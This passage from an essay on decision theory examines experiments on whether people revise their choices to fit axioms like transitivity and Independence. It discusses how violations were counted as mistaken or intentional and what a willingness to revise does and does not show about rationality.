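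### Was the experiment biased towards the axioms?

Herweg and colleagues argue that the opposite rules may have made the real axioms look better. They also object that Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only among people who had adopted an axiom, which left out the people most likely to reject it. So in their own experiment they dropped the opposite rules, called the axioms "choice assistants", and let everyone reconsider all the relevant choices, including those that fitted the axiom. They tested transitivity and three other axioms, but not Independence in its full form.

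This time 68% of people adopted transitivity. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up both endorsing and following the axiom, and intentional if the person ended up doing neither. Of the transitivity violations that fit either definition, 73% were intentional.

Much of the apparent contradiction between the two experiments comes from how the researchers counted. If we count only people who adopted transitivity at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, fewer than half of their violations were intentional.

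The word "intentional" is also too strong. Herweg and colleagues count a violation as intentional even if someone prefers from the start to make her own choices, produces a cycle, and then changes nothing. She may have had no objection to transitivity, and may have just liked choosing for herself or not bothered to revise. Across all four axioms, only 29% of the intentional violations came from people who had first adopted the axiom and then dropped it. Those people are better evidence that someone can consider an axiom and reject it.

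Some people may have kept their cycles to avoid regret, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. Herweg and colleagues chose gambles for which keeping a cycle to avoid regret would make sense, and their usual format showed what each gamble would pay in each state. Yet in a simpler format, which didn't show which payments would occur in the same state, 83% of the clear violations of transitivity were still intentional. If regret is part of what a person gets, as in some of the earlier cases, someone who chooses to avoid it may not have a cycle at all.

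Researchers can also reduce pressure by not mentioning the axioms. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students faced the same decision described in different ways, and then saw where their answers conflicted. On average, their reconsidered choices fitted all but one of the axioms better, including some consequences of Independence. The exception involved a counterfactual reference point.

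These students could still guess that the researchers wanted consistent answers, but nobody had asked them to endorse a rule. In several other experiments, people just faced the same choices again, and according to Herweg and colleagues, their choices also tended to move closer to expected utility theory. So pressure to obey a stated axiom can't be the whole explanation for revision. But as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out, if people don't know which principle is at stake, it is less clear that their second answer is better informed than their first.

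### Does willingness to revise show that an axiom binds?

When people revise their choices to fit an axiom, that doesn't show that rationality requires the axiom. If it did, the online experiment would be evidence that rationality requires the opposite of Independence, since people changed their choices to fit that too. Unwillingness to revise doesn't show that an axiom isn't required either, because people can stick to a mistake after someone explains it to them.

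A revised choice also may not reveal what someone really prefers, because a participant with no preference between two lotteries loses nothing by changing her choice to fit the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck couldn't identify people who were indifferent. One of their online participants said that the choices that broke the rule were the ones that had troubled her most, and that she had switched them all to follow it. She may have corrected a mistake, or she may have used the rule to choose between lotteries when she had no preference.

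Participants also adopted transitivity before seeing any hard cases. A rule about coloured circles gave them no reason to think of torture and hangnails, or Fred and his lunches. A defender of cyclic preferences can say that participants accepted a principle that works well for most choices, without considering the disputed cases.

Nielsen and Rehbeck call a violation of an axiom a mistake if the person wouldn't maintain it once she fully understood the axiom and her choices. By that definition, most of the cycles in their experiment were probably mistakes, so the people who made them had a reason by their own standards to revise their choices, independent of any philosopher's argument. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design the experiment to show how revised choices differ from the originals. It would be useful to know whether people who remove a cycle give up the choice they made last, the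 one they found hardest, or the one they cared about least.
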